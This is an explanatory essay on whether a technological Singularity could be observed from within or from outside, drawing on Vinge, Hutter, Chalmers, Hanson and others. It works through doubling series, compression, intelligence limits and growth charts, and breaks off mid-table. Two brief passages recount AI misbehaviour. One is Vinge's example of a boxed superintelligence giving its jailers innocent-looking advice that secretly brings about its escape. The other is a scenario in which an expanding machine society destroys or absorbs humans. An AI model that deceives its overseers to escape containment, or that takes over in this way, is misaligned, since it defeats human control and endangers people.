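# Can a Singularity be observed from within, and could a far more intelligent observer describe it to humans?

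## What is meant by a Singularity and by observing one

A technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence rapidly grows far beyond the human level. Most of the literature deals with whether such a period will come, how soon, and how dangerous it would be. Some writers also argue that nobody could observe a Singularity while it happened, and that a mind far above the human level could not describe it to people. Much of the dispute over these claims is confused because writers have used "Singularity" in at least three senses and "observe" in several more.

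### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966, usually dated to 1965 by later writers) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and human intelligence would soon be left far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. He had already described this loop in an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), where he expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines once a machine could design its own improvement.

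The basic argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that improvements don't become so much harder to find with each generation of machines that the gains die out. It doesn't specify whether each round of improvement takes a day or a decade, or what anyone would see, though Good did expect the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way".

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician at San Diego State University, made that last point central to the subject. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This intelligence might come from computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge used a comparison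 with evolution to argue that change would then be fast. Animals adapt to problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to run such trials faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

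The models are whatever people use to forecast, such as trend lines, economic theory, and a rough sense of what other people will do. As evidence that these models were already failing, Vinge cited writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate technology carefully and had begun to meet "an opaque wall across the future". Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* includes an earlier and blunter version of this claim, that an author who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

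The word "singularity" was applied to technical progress before Vinge's essay. Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 recollection of a talk with John von Neumann about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thinks von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considers superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity. The essay distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better mind. Vinge doubts that speed alone would produce a better mind, since a dog's mind that ran for a thousand years of its own time might never reach a single human insight. Likewise, a speed explosion (rapid growth of computing speed) need not make any mind more intelligent, so it differs from an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. A patient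 listener could presumably follow a fast human-like mind by replaying its thoughts slowly, but slow replay would not obviously help with thoughts of a kind the listener cannot have.

### The black-hole metaphor

By the definition in SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, a mathematical singularity is a point where an equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving useful results. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has one at the centre of a black hole, where the equations give an infinite density and the theory can no longer say what happens. Around the centre lies the event horizon, a surface from behind which no light or other signal can reach the outside. The article *Technological singularity* sets out Vinge's comparison in these terms: people lose the ability to predict events after superintelligence arrives, much as physics loses its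 ability to predict at the singularity beyond the horizon. (A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual task.)

People often confuse the singularity with the horizon. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, in summarizing Vinge's essay, puts the singularity at the edge of the black hole, where the horizon is. At a singularity the theory itself breaks down for everyone who relies on it, whereas the effect of a horizon depends on where the observer is. A traveller who falls into a very large black hole feels nothing special on crossing the horizon, while a distant observer never sees the crossing completed. The physics of black holes is no evidence about minds, though the comparison may appeal to people partly because it fits the idea that insiders notice nothing and outsiders lose sight of the event. The comparison is also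 imperfect, because a horizon stops every outgoing signal and nothing similar would stop a superintelligence from sending people a message. Anyone who thinks the message would fail needs a separate argument about the people who receive it.

Vinge used "Singularity" as a metaphor for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to take over. He never meant that anything becomes infinite, and he conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the label's greatest weakness. He explained this most clearly in 1998, after the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied, as Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In his replies, Vinge also reduced the thesis to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and that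 it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) again described what lies beyond the Singularity as less knowable than what came before.

"Less understandable" is a much weaker claim than an opaque wall, because it allows for degrees and partial knowledge. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Hanson gave up on the exchange, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a little unfair, since Vinge also said in the replies that intuition still favoured the strong version, in which superhumans are unknowable. But a critic who refutes the opaque wall still has to answer Vinge's weaker claim.

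### Three meanings and a strict one

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term and identifies three main groups among them, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had noted in 1998. In the first group, the Singularity is very fast technological change. In the second, it is the arrival of superintelligence, usually through an intelligence explosion. In the third, it is a date beyond which nobody can usefully forecast events.

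Fast change, superintelligence and unpredictability could each occur without the others. An economy might grow very fast with no intelligence in it above the human level, which Vinge thought would produce a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. A superintelligence might arrive and change little for years because it lacked factories or interest. A war can make everyone's forecasts wrong without any intelligent machine being involved. The evidence for each also differs. An observer can detect fast change with clocks and statistics, and can detect a superintelligence with tests of ability until the testers run out of questions they can mark. Unpredictability can be detected only through failed forecasts, and the finding depends on whose forecasts they are.

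In *Re: Black Goo*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) argued that if the Singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, then it is "observer-moment relative", meaning that it does not occur for a person who finds some meaningful prediction to make, even if computing power explodes and everything else looks just as Vinge described. He proposed calling that point "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosive change itself. This is sound advice, because if one good forecast could prevent the Singularity for the forecaster, asking whether anyone can observe it would be close to a play on words. Defining the Singularity by the growth of machine intelligence, as at the start of this section, leaves a real question about who could notice that growth. The limit on forecasting is then a separate concept, the "prediction horizon", which is always relative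 to a particular observer at a particular time.

Mixing the meanings also produces contradictions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished schools of thought that match the three groups, and complained that people mash them into "Singularity paste". He noted that the schools' modest claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Someone who extends today's growth curve for computing to 2099 assumes that the curve will still hold after superhuman minds arrive. But nobody can make that forecast if those minds are absolutely unpredictable, and progress will outpace the curve if they improve themselves explosively.

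In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) defines a singularity more strictly, as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. Exponential growth does not qualify, because a quantity that doubles every year is still finite on every date. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. All the doublings together then take 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 years, so the formula reaches infinity two years from the start. This is hyperbolic growth, and a simple formula for it is x(t) = A/(T − t), where A sets the scale and T is the date of the infinity. The value doubles each time the remaining time T − t halves.

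Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in this strict sense. Sandberg found few if any writers who think infinite progress is plausible, though the physicist Frank Tipler, who has a theory about the final state of a collapsing universe, may be the exception. Sandberg adds that the mathematical name has led people to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical, which is a mistake because very large finite growth breaks no physical law. "Observable" is the most important word in Hutter's definition here because it raises the question of who is observing.

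### The possible observers

Two of the candidate observers come from Hutter. An insider is a mind that takes part in the Singularity and changes with it; Hutter has in mind software living in a simulated world. An outsider is an unaccelerated biological human who watches. A person might start as an outsider and gradually become an insider if the Singularity came through closer links between people and computers, one of the routes Vinge describes. Vinge recommended that route in a 2005 talk, partly because it might let human researchers keep up with events.

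Another kind of observer looks back afterwards, with records and knowledge of the outcome. Vinge would have liked to be in that position, and wrote that he would be more comfortable if the event were a thousand years away instead of twenty. How much hindsight helps probably depends on the speed of the event. In the 2005 talk, a "hard takeoff" takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors, so outsiders would have almost no time to watch it and might learn of it only from its results. A "soft takeoff" takes years, so many people would live through it and leave records, though Vinge allows that they might still disagree about when it began and ended.

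The last candidate is a superintelligence that reports to humans. It may have been an insider, or it may only have studied the event. Its report is testimony, and the value of that testimony to humans depends on how much of it they can understand and check.

### Predicting, detecting, understanding and being told

Chess shows how far apart these abilities are. Yudkowsky uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to give the strong argument for unpredictability, which is that knowing where Deep Blue would move requires playing at its level. That may be right about single moves, but a spectator who could not have predicted any of them can tell from the final position that the machine has won. A strong player who studies the game may come to understand why an odd-looking move worked, and can then use the idea in other games. A beginner can be told that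 the move wins, believe it, and even check it by playing out the replies with a computer's help, without understanding why it wins.

So failure at one of these is little evidence of failure at the others. Hal Finney, a contributor to the mailing-list debate that followed Hanson's invitation, suggested that people might predict some of what far superior minds do without understanding them, as ants do with humans (Finney 1998). Vinge's essay implicitly separates prediction from detection. It describes an opaque wall, but it also lists symptoms by which people could recognise the approach of a Singularity, among them the automation of higher and higher levels of work and the ever faster spread of new ideas. Vinge expected the triggering event itself to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it, but people can notice an event they failed to predict, as they do with earthquakes.

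Being told about a Singularity needs the most careful definition, because a person could verify what they are told without understanding it. Verifying a statement means establishing that it is true, with or without grasping why. Understanding it means grasping why, and the test is whether a person can use the idea on new problems. Vinge illustrates the difference in a warning about keeping a superintelligence locked up. He imagines a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could think up "helpful advice" for them that would incidentally bring about an escape. The jailers would understand every word of the advice without seeing what it was for.

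### The claims to test

With these terms in place, the sceptical position comes apart into three claims.

One claim about detection is that insiders would not notice a Singularity. Hutter raises it by asking whether anyone inside an explosion could feel it if everything sped up uniformly. The claim fails if insiders have access to anything that does not change in step with them, such as an outside clock or an old record they can still read.

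*Outsiders could not recognise a Singularity.* Hutter suggests that a sufficiently advanced virtual world might look like random noise from outside, and Vinge allows in his 1998 replies that people might take a superintelligence for just another force of nature. In both cases outsiders detect something but don't recognise it as a mind, or a society of minds, growing more intelligent. To refute the claim, evidence would therefore have to show that people can connect large changes with intelligence, not only that they can notice them.

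*A far higher mind could not tell us about it.* The best-known expression of this claim is Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish. In its strongest form, the claim is that such a mind could give people no true and informative account at all. A single intelligible sentence would disprove this. A more moderate form is that people could receive and even verify true statements about the Singularity without ever understanding why they are true. The mildest form is that some part of the account would always remain beyond human understanding. This is much harder to refute, but people could still learn a great deal if it were true.

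## Thought experiment: a society of minds that keeps speeding up

Hutter's 2012 article is still the fullest attempt to work out what insiders and outsiders would see. His thought experiment raises the question of whether intelligence exploded at all if the insiders feel nothing unusual and the outsiders see only noise. Hutter compares this to the old question of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it.

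The thought experiment is set in a virtual society, like the online world Second Life, whose first inhabitants are scanned human minds. They are separate individuals who compete and cooperate, and they are clever enough to design more intelligent successors. Hutter assumes that a computer could in principle simulate everything in nature, including human brains, though he thinks the conclusions seldom depend on this assumption. The inhabitants' experience depends on how much computing power they have and how they use it.

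### What the insiders would notice

Suppose first that computing power stays fixed. Life inside goes on much as it does outside, with new inventions, fashions and art. Copying an object is easier than in the physical world, but nobody can build a faster computer, because every virtual machine shares the same hardware. Hutter expects upheavals that the inhabitants would notice, perhaps even the collapse of their society. He finds an intelligence explosion implausible there, even if the inhabitants keep improving their algorithms. This may be the weakest step in his argument, because better algorithms can get a lot more out of old hardware. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives the example of computer chess, where a modern program on a ten-year-old computer is a better choice than a ten-year-old program on a modern one.

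Suppose computing power grows and all of the increase goes into running the whole world faster, minds and surroundings alike. A clock on a virtual wall speeds up as much as the mind that reads it, so an hour's walk still takes an hour by the clock and feels like an hour. Nobody inside could detect the change without a window on the physical world. Through that window, outsiders would seem slower but no less intelligent. Even the insiders' computers would not seem to improve. When human engineers get a chip that is twice as fast, an hour-long calculation takes them half an hour. If their own minds also ran on that chip, that half hour of outside time would still feel like an hour to them.

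The extra computing power could instead support more inhabitants. Each mind then keeps its old speed and share of computing power, so its intelligence stays bounded and no individual experiences an intelligence explosion, though everyone would notice the population growth. Outsiders would see a larger society that produces more inventions per year. Hutter allows that such a society might count as a super-organism with an exploding intelligence of its own, since a bee hive seems cleverer than a bee. But it isn't obvious how far this scales, or that larger groups make more intelligent decisions. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives less weight to numbers alone, arguing that no quantity of chimpanzees could match the intellectual output of one human.

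In the remaining cases, only the mind or its environment speeds up. If the environment speeds up, it is as if slow colleagues suddenly answered at once. The mind has more information for each decision but less time to think about it. If the mind speeds up, it can think at length about every observation but must wait a long time for the next one. Hutter thinks either change could improve decisions up to a point, because a mind with limited computing power can only search through so much information, and there may be a limit to what thought can do with scarce data. Insiders would notice both changes, because the speed of their minds relative to their surroundings would change.

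The case of the faster mind also shows how hard it is to separate speed from intelligence. The mind itself sees only a slower world, but observers who live at the environment's pace see it make better decisions in the same time, which looks like greater intelligence. In *The Singularity*, a reply to Hutter and others who had commented on his earlier work on the subject, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a more extreme case, a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He puts such a being many levels above humans, even if its methods of thought are no better than theirs.

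### The doubling series

Hutter quotes a short argument from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring Into the Singularity" for the claim that such a society would keep speeding up. While humans do the research, computing speed doubles every two years. The doubling presumably depends on the two years of work, not on calendar time, so speed should double every two subjective years for whoever does the research. If minds running on computers take over the research, their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so they fit the next two years of work into one calendar year, and the two after that into six months.

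Measured from outside, the doublings take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … years, and their sum approaches 4 without passing it. After n doublings, the society runs 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start, its members have lived 2n years, and 4/2ⁿ years remain before the four-year mark.

| Doublings | Years insiders have lived | Outside time left | Inside time per outside second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 years | 1 second |
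| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 seconds |
| 10 | 20 | 34 hours | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 40 | 2 minutes | 12 days |
| 30 | 60 | 0.12 seconds | 34 years |
| 40 | 80 | 0.0001 seconds | 35,000 years |

Someone who joined the society at 30 would be 70 after 20 doublings, and the rest of their life would fit into the last two minutes of outside time. The growth is hyperbolic when measured from outside but exponential by the insiders' calendar, with a doubling time of two years.

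The four-year total depends on each improvement arriving all at once, at the end of a generation. If speed rose smoothly, the formula would give infinite speed after about 2.9 years (2/ln 2). In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky starts from a doubling time of 18 months and gets a total of 36 months, though he says nobody need believe this figure as a quantitative estimate.

The idea is older than Yudkowsky's essay. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that this halving time halves once artificial researchers match the human computer-science community in numbers. If a year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to a tenth of that community, his equations reach infinity after about 11 years. With a tenth of that money, they reach it in under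 22. Solomonoff remarked that such infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he predicted only a growth factor of at least 100.

Yudkowsky, like Hutter, expects physics to rule out the infinity. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) reworks the series as a differential equation and calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". But a large part of the table may be physically possible. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives reasons to think that minds could run a million times faster than human brains, which is about 20 doublings. Nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and each neural operation gives off about a million times more heat than thermodynamics requires. A mind at that speed would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and through the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in less than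 21 hours. Growth might still not get that far. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the growth assumptions behind such forecasts lack support.

The series also doesn't involve better minds. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, a mailing-list message announcing the essay, said the essay was meant to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". Yet everyone in the series could be an ordinary person on a fast computer. Yudkowsky conceded this in 2008, writing that the scenario avoids the difficult and interesting part of the problem. He also thought somebody in such a society was bound to try to make the minds more intelligent, and the society would not contain anyone smarter than a human until that happened.

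### The black hole in reverse

Hutter points out that the series reverses what happens when an astronaut falls into a black hole. The astronaut reaches the singularity in a finite time by their own watch, but a distant observer sees them slow down and never cross the horizon. In the virtual society, insiders have unlimited time, while outsiders wait only four years.

The reversal occurs because an astronaut's clock near a black hole runs slow compared with a distant observer's, while extra computing power makes the virtual society's clock run fast. Light from close to the horizon takes longer and longer to get away, so the astronaut's last moments before the horizon reach the observer over an unlimited time. In the virtual society, an unlimited number of inside years fits into a few outside ones. If the astronaut sent a signal every second, the observer would receive them at ever longer intervals,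 whereas signals from the society would arrive ever closer together until no instrument could separate them. The insiders at their window are in the position of the black hole's distant observer, since they see the other side slow almost to a halt.

### Why insiders would probably notice

The doubling series fits badly with a speed-up that nobody notices. The insiders do the research that makes the computers faster, and Hutter has them send blueprints to factories in the physical world. Those who design the hardware know what it is for. They also need contact with the outside to get it built, and that contact would let them detect the speed-up.

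Those factories would also serve as a clock. If a plant needed one outside week to make the next generation of chips, a society whose speed had doubled 20 times would wait 20,000 of its own years for them. *Sustained Strong Recursion* avoids this delay by supposing that robots, manipulators and sensors all speed up on the same curve as the minds. In that version, a citizen may notice only that the planets seem to have slowed down again.

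Communication across the machine is harder to speed up, because signals can't travel faster than light. At 20 doublings, light covers less than 300 metres in one inside second. A signal between two parts of the machine 3,000 kilometres apart would take nearly three inside hours, up from a hundredth of a second before the doublings. The operators could hide the delay by pausing the whole world until its slowest signal arrived, but the world would then run more slowly. A more compact machine would have shorter delays but less room for hardware.

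In his reply to Hutter, Chalmers accepts that insiders might fail to detect a perfectly uniform speed explosion, but he expects the virtual world to contain some unaccelerated processes for comparison. He also expects changes in algorithms to produce differences in quality that would be noticeable no matter how fast everything ran.

Insiders could find such differences with old tests, although the tests would not reveal a pure change of speed. A mind that needed three inside hours for an examination before a uniform speed-up would still need three afterwards and get the same mark. If the minds had become more intelligent, they would get higher marks or finish in less inside time than the old papers record. Software minds could make a better comparison than people can, by waking a backup copy of someone from 20 years earlier and setting it the same problem. Hutter expects copying to take few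 resources in a virtual world. The society might lose its archives or stop caring about them, but rapid growth does not make that inevitable.

So Hutter's argument works for a speed explosion in a sealed world. But if no mind there becomes more intelligent, the insiders have missed a change of pace, not a Singularity. Hutter concludes only that insiders would not *necessarily* experience the explosion if they accelerate at the same pace as everything around them.

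Insiders might even notice things that outsiders miss. *Sustained Strong Recursion* considers a period in which chips stop improving for what are, for the insiders, ten subjective years. At 20 doublings, an outsider would see progress pause for only five minutes.

### The view from outside

What outsiders see depends on whether the growth is inward or outward. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers until it becomes "computronium", the best computer that physics allows per unit of matter. In an outward explosion, the computers' efficiency stays the same, but they take up more and more matter. Hutter describes the current growth of computing as a mixture, since computers are getting both faster and more numerous.

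Outsiders could watch an inward explosion from a safe distance. For a while they could record what happens inside and replay it in slow motion, with a growing delay. The first 20 doublings contain 40 years of inside history and take just under 4 years outside, so viewers who replayed them slowed to normal speed would finish 36 years late. At that point, a recording of one outside minute would take two years to watch. Hutter expects the recording equipment to fail eventually, after which outsiders could still monitor coarse statistical and thermal properties. He doubts that they would still connect these properties with intelligence, and they would probably see an interesting physical process instead of a society.

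The insiders could help by slowing down and passing on information at the fastest rate people can digest. Hutter thinks this would work only briefly, because a human brain has limited capacity. Attaching computers to the brain wouldn't remove that limit, because only the artificial part would keep growing. Solomonoff had also worried that people couldn't absorb new ideas fast enough. He imagined relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year, when any one of them might take a person years to understand. He proposed that the machines explain each new technology clearly, and he thought people would be foolish to use one they couldn't understand.

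The difference in speed alone need not end the conversation. After 20 doublings, an insider would experience a ten-second wait for a human's answer as four months. But Hutter notes elsewhere in the article that virtual lives could run at different speeds, so the society could keep a few slow members as go-betweens. They would have to summarise, and so would outsiders studying the recordings, as historians already do because they have far more records than anyone could read.

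Outsiders would also remember how the process began. Hutter agrees that they would observe faster thought, and possibly rising intelligence, up to a point. People who had watched the first ten doublings and knew which machines the society ran on would have good reason to link later changes in those machines to intelligence. They could be mistaken about the details, and they might not be able to tell continued growth from a society that had gone wrong. Chalmers is more inclined than Hutter to think that outsiders would notice something, since even an inward explosion would probably have external effects, but he agrees that they probably couldn't observe all of it.

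Hanson disputes the idea that understanding stops at some point. In *Hutter on Singularity*, a blog post about the article, he compares outsiders with foragers living near farming societies and farmers living near industrial cities. The new societies changed faster, and the faster they changed, the harder they were for outsiders to understand, but Hanson finds no sharp boundary at which understanding became impossible. Because his cases have humans on both sides, they are better evidence about differences in speed than in intelligence.

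An outward explosion would be much harder to overlook. The growing society would compete with outsiders for matter and energy, and Hutter expects the outsiders to lose because they are less intelligent. They could flee for a time, but the expansion might approach the speed of light, and it would then overtake them and either destroy them or convert them into insiders. Chalmers thinks there may be a brief period of interaction first, "or alternatively, sudden death". Hanson is less sure that the newcomers would take everything. Farmers quickly displaced foragers from land they could farm, but industry has needed much less land, and farming has survived beside it for many of industry's doubling times.

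### Compression and noise

Hutter also argues from information theory that outsiders might see only noise. A virtual society has good reasons to compress its information, such as saving memory, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise.

For example, suppose a message is a random sequence of the letters A, B and C, in which A has a probability of one half and B and C a quarter each. An efficient code writes A as 0, B as 10 and C as 11, so ABCA becomes 010110. In a long message, each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came before it. To someone who doesn't know the code, the message looks like a record of coin tosses. A perfectly compressed message has no pattern, because the sender could use any remaining pattern to shorten it further.

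Lachmann, Newman and Moore extended this result to light and radio waves in *The Physical Limits of Communication*. For a given amount of energy, the signal that carries the most information has the spectrum of black-body radiation, the glow that a perfect absorber gives off because it is warm. A one-watt signal between a transmitter and a receiver of one square metre each, one metre apart, could carry at most about 1.6 × 10²¹ bits per second. The transmission would look like heat to anyone who didn't know the code. The paper presents this as a thought experiment and doesn't show how anyone could build such a transmitter.

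Both results apply only to someone without the decoder. Anyone with the three-letter table above can turn 010110 back into ABCA, and insiders who wanted outsiders to follow events could give them the table. They could also compress less. If A is 00, B is 01 and C is 10, messages are a third longer on average, but the pair 11 never occurs and half the pairs are 00. A stranger who read the digits in pairs would soon see that they weren't coin tosses.

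*Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) describes signals that would stand out because natural sources could not produce them, such as extremely short pulses of light and extremely narrow spectral lines. The paper warns against assuming that alien technology would use such signals, especially when eavesdropping on messages meant for someone else. Outsiders would have the same difficulty detecting a virtual society that was not trying to reach them.

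Even a perfectly efficient signal might attract attention. In *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate*, Hippke (2017) replies to Lachmann and colleagues that almost no natural source is a perfect black body, because the elements in a star absorb light at particular wavelengths. He cites a search of 789,593 stellar spectra that found only 17 stars within about 1% of a perfect black body. Hippke would treat a perfect one as extraordinary evidence of artificial origin, unless it was a black hole or a very young star. He adds that a practical sender would avoid the wavelengths that interstellar gas absorbs, which would leave sharp, unnatural-looking gaps in the spectrum.

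A virtual society would be easier to identify than a distant transmitter, because outsiders would know where its computers were and could track its electricity use and its orders from the factories. Even if the data coming out of those computers looked random, that would be weak evidence that nothing intelligent was happening inside them.

Understanding a signal is much harder than recognising it. *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022) surveys mathematical work on how parties who share no language can still achieve a goal together, provided they are "sufficiently helpful" to each other and meet some technical conditions. Misunderstandings can still occur, and the examples are very simple, such as an exchange between a server and a printer. The work is some evidence that parties can cooperate without a common language, but it isn't direct evidence about whether humans could grasp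 a superintelligence's ideas.

Hutter adds that too much information can amount to none. A library of every possible book has no information content, because picking out the right book takes as much information as the book contains. The same would be true of a society that produced every possible output without selection. The agents in Hutter's society would have little reason to do that, because they have goals and compete for scarce computing power.

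### An upper bound on intelligence

If speed were the only difference between insiders and outsiders, good enough recordings would let the outsiders follow events in slow motion. Hutter thinks speed could be the only difference if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are not far below it.

He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He and the AI researcher Shane Legg developed a formula that gives every agent a score between 0 and 1. The score is the agent's expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI, an idealised agent that makes optimal decisions given infinite computing power, has the highest score. No real computer can run AIXI exactly, but a machine could come closer and closer to its score.

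In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe games, intelligence would have a limit, because no one could be more intelligent than a player who never made a mistake. Faster computers would let such players finish their games sooner without playing any better, so there could be a speed explosion but no intelligence explosion. An observer who tested the players would see their scores stop rising once everyone played perfectly.

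Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. No feasible computer could do that, so players can keep improving without ever reaching the limit. Hutter gives perfect play a score of 1 and imagines programs whose score I rises steadily towards it. Intelligence doesn't explode on this scale, but it does if one measures it as 1/(1 − I). A program that scores 0.9 then has an intelligence of 10, and one that scores 0.999 has 1,000. The new measure goes to infinity as I approaches 1, although the programs play the same games as before. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. This dependence on scale makes it hard to detect an intelligence explosion from a graph, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which Hutter co-wrote, lists the lack of a clear measure of intelligence among the objections to the Singularity.

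If intelligence has an upper limit, the last improvements before it would still matter. In a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide who survives or who gets to transform the universe, much as a fraction of a second can decide a race. The real world is far richer than chess, and Hutter leaves open whether intelligence in it has any limit.

For human observers, their distance from the limit matters more than whether a limit exists. Hutter can't rule out that people are already close to it. If they are, even machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but still comprehensible to them. He doubts this, because humans are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster, the same is true of dogs and worms, and he sees no good reason why the series should end with humans. Chalmers agrees that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had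 come close to the limit of what is possible. If they are right, slow replay would help outsiders most with the early part of an intelligence explosion, while the insiders' thoughts were still close to human ones, and less and less after that.

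## Growth curves and measurements: can participants tell that they are in one?

Machine intelligence is also growing quickly outside Hutter's imaginary society, and the participants have clocks, records and statistics. Some writers think these would help little, because a Singularity always seems to be in the near future, whenever someone looks for it.

### A horizon that moves with the observer

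In the mailing-list debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Michael Lorrey described a Singularity as the limit of what a particular person could imagine about the future, rather than a destination. He thought that people with little technology might already find internet culture incomprehensible, so its members would be beyond the Singularity from those people's point of view. The members themselves felt like ordinary humans. As technology made them more intelligent, they would see further ahead and still feel like ordinary humans. Lorrey concluded that the Singularity "is ALWAYS in the future" and that nobody will ever reach it.

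Vinge partly agreed, replying that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the event as a horizon, and that augmented participants "might take it in stride". He still preferred "singularity", partly because human minds had been flexible enough to cope with every earlier technological horizon, but he expected this change to be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He also thought that "horizon" wrongly suggests that the same person approaches it and passes it. Although one could call a child an enhanced four-cell embryo, Vinge thought the change from one to the other was too large for that description.

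People can take a change in stride and still notice it. Adults take their ability to read for granted, but they know they once couldn't read.

Lorrey's claim is about the prediction horizon, and whether it holds depends on the shape of the growth. Suppose a person can make useful forecasts until technology is eight times as powerful as it is at the time of the forecast. If technology doubles every five years, that horizon is always 15 years away, even if the person's foresight never improves. If technology instead follows a hyperbolic curve, C/(T − t), it becomes eight times as powerful once seven eighths of the remaining time before T has passed. The horizon is then 17.5 years away when T is 20 years away, and 21 months away when T is two years away. Lorrey's claim fails in this case even for someone with much better foresight, because the horizon of a person who could cope with a millionfold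 change would still fall before T.

### Kelly's exponential curves

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, has a mathematical argument for a similar conclusion. He wrote *The Singularity Is Always Near* for The Technium in 2006 and reposted it in 2026 because he thought people were still making the same mistake. He argues against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who uses charts of exponential growth to predict a Singularity. On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve seems to shoot upwards at the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. If someone extends the chart by ten years, the part that looked vertical flattens out and the curve looks vertical at the new edge instead.

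Kelly is right about this. If x(t) = Ae^(kt), then x(t + s) = e^(ks) · x(t), so moving s years along the curve multiplies every value by the same number, and the curve looks the same once the vertical axis is rescaled. With a doubling time of two years, at any date the quantity is 32 times what it was ten years earlier and 1/32 of what it will be ten years later. The point where the line seems to turn upwards depends on the chart's axes, so a forecaster can't use it to date the Singularity. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same number, the line is straight and has no upturn.

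The argument fails for hyperbolic growth. In C/(T − t), the date T is the same no matter when the observer measures. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which a participant with a clock can measure. If a quantity takes eight years to double and then four, the formula puts T four years after the second doubling. If it takes eight years both times, the growth looks exponential and there is no T. Real data are noisy, and real growth must slow down before it becomes infinite, so two doublings would prove little, but a long run of shrinking doubling times would be much stronger evidence of hyperbolic growth.

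The clock does have to be independent of the growth, unlike the clocks inside Hutter's uniformly accelerating society.

### What a log-log chart does to the picture

Kelly confuses the two kinds of growth when he discusses Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity". The chart plots major events in the history of life and technology, with the time before the present on one axis and the time until the next event on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line. Kelly takes this for exponential growth and argues that any such chart will show a singularity at time zero, the present.

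But exponential growth gives a straight line when only one axis is logarithmic. When both axes are logarithmic, a straight line means a power law. If the line's slope is one, the time from each event to the next is a fixed fraction of the time from that event to the present. If that fraction is a tenth, the next event came 100,000 years after one that happened a million years ago, and 100 years after one that happened a thousand years ago. The events get closer together towards the present, as the doublings do in Yudkowsky's series, so the chart describes hyperbolic growth with T set to today.

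Today's date appears on the chart because the chart-maker counted backwards from it. On a logarithmic axis, the period from one to ten years ago takes up as much space as the period from ten million to a hundred million years ago. Shifting the starting date by a few centuries therefore makes no visible difference to the older points, which would line up just as well if the count began in 1800. Kelly's example is Benjamin Franklin, who could have drawn the chart in 1800 and decided that the Singularity was happening then.

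Franklin could have checked, though. If events followed the one-tenth rule and T was 2040, the gaps before each next event would have been as follows.

| Years before 1800 | Gap if T were 1800 | Gap if T is 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 years | 100,024 years |
| 10,000 | 1,000 years | 1,024 years |
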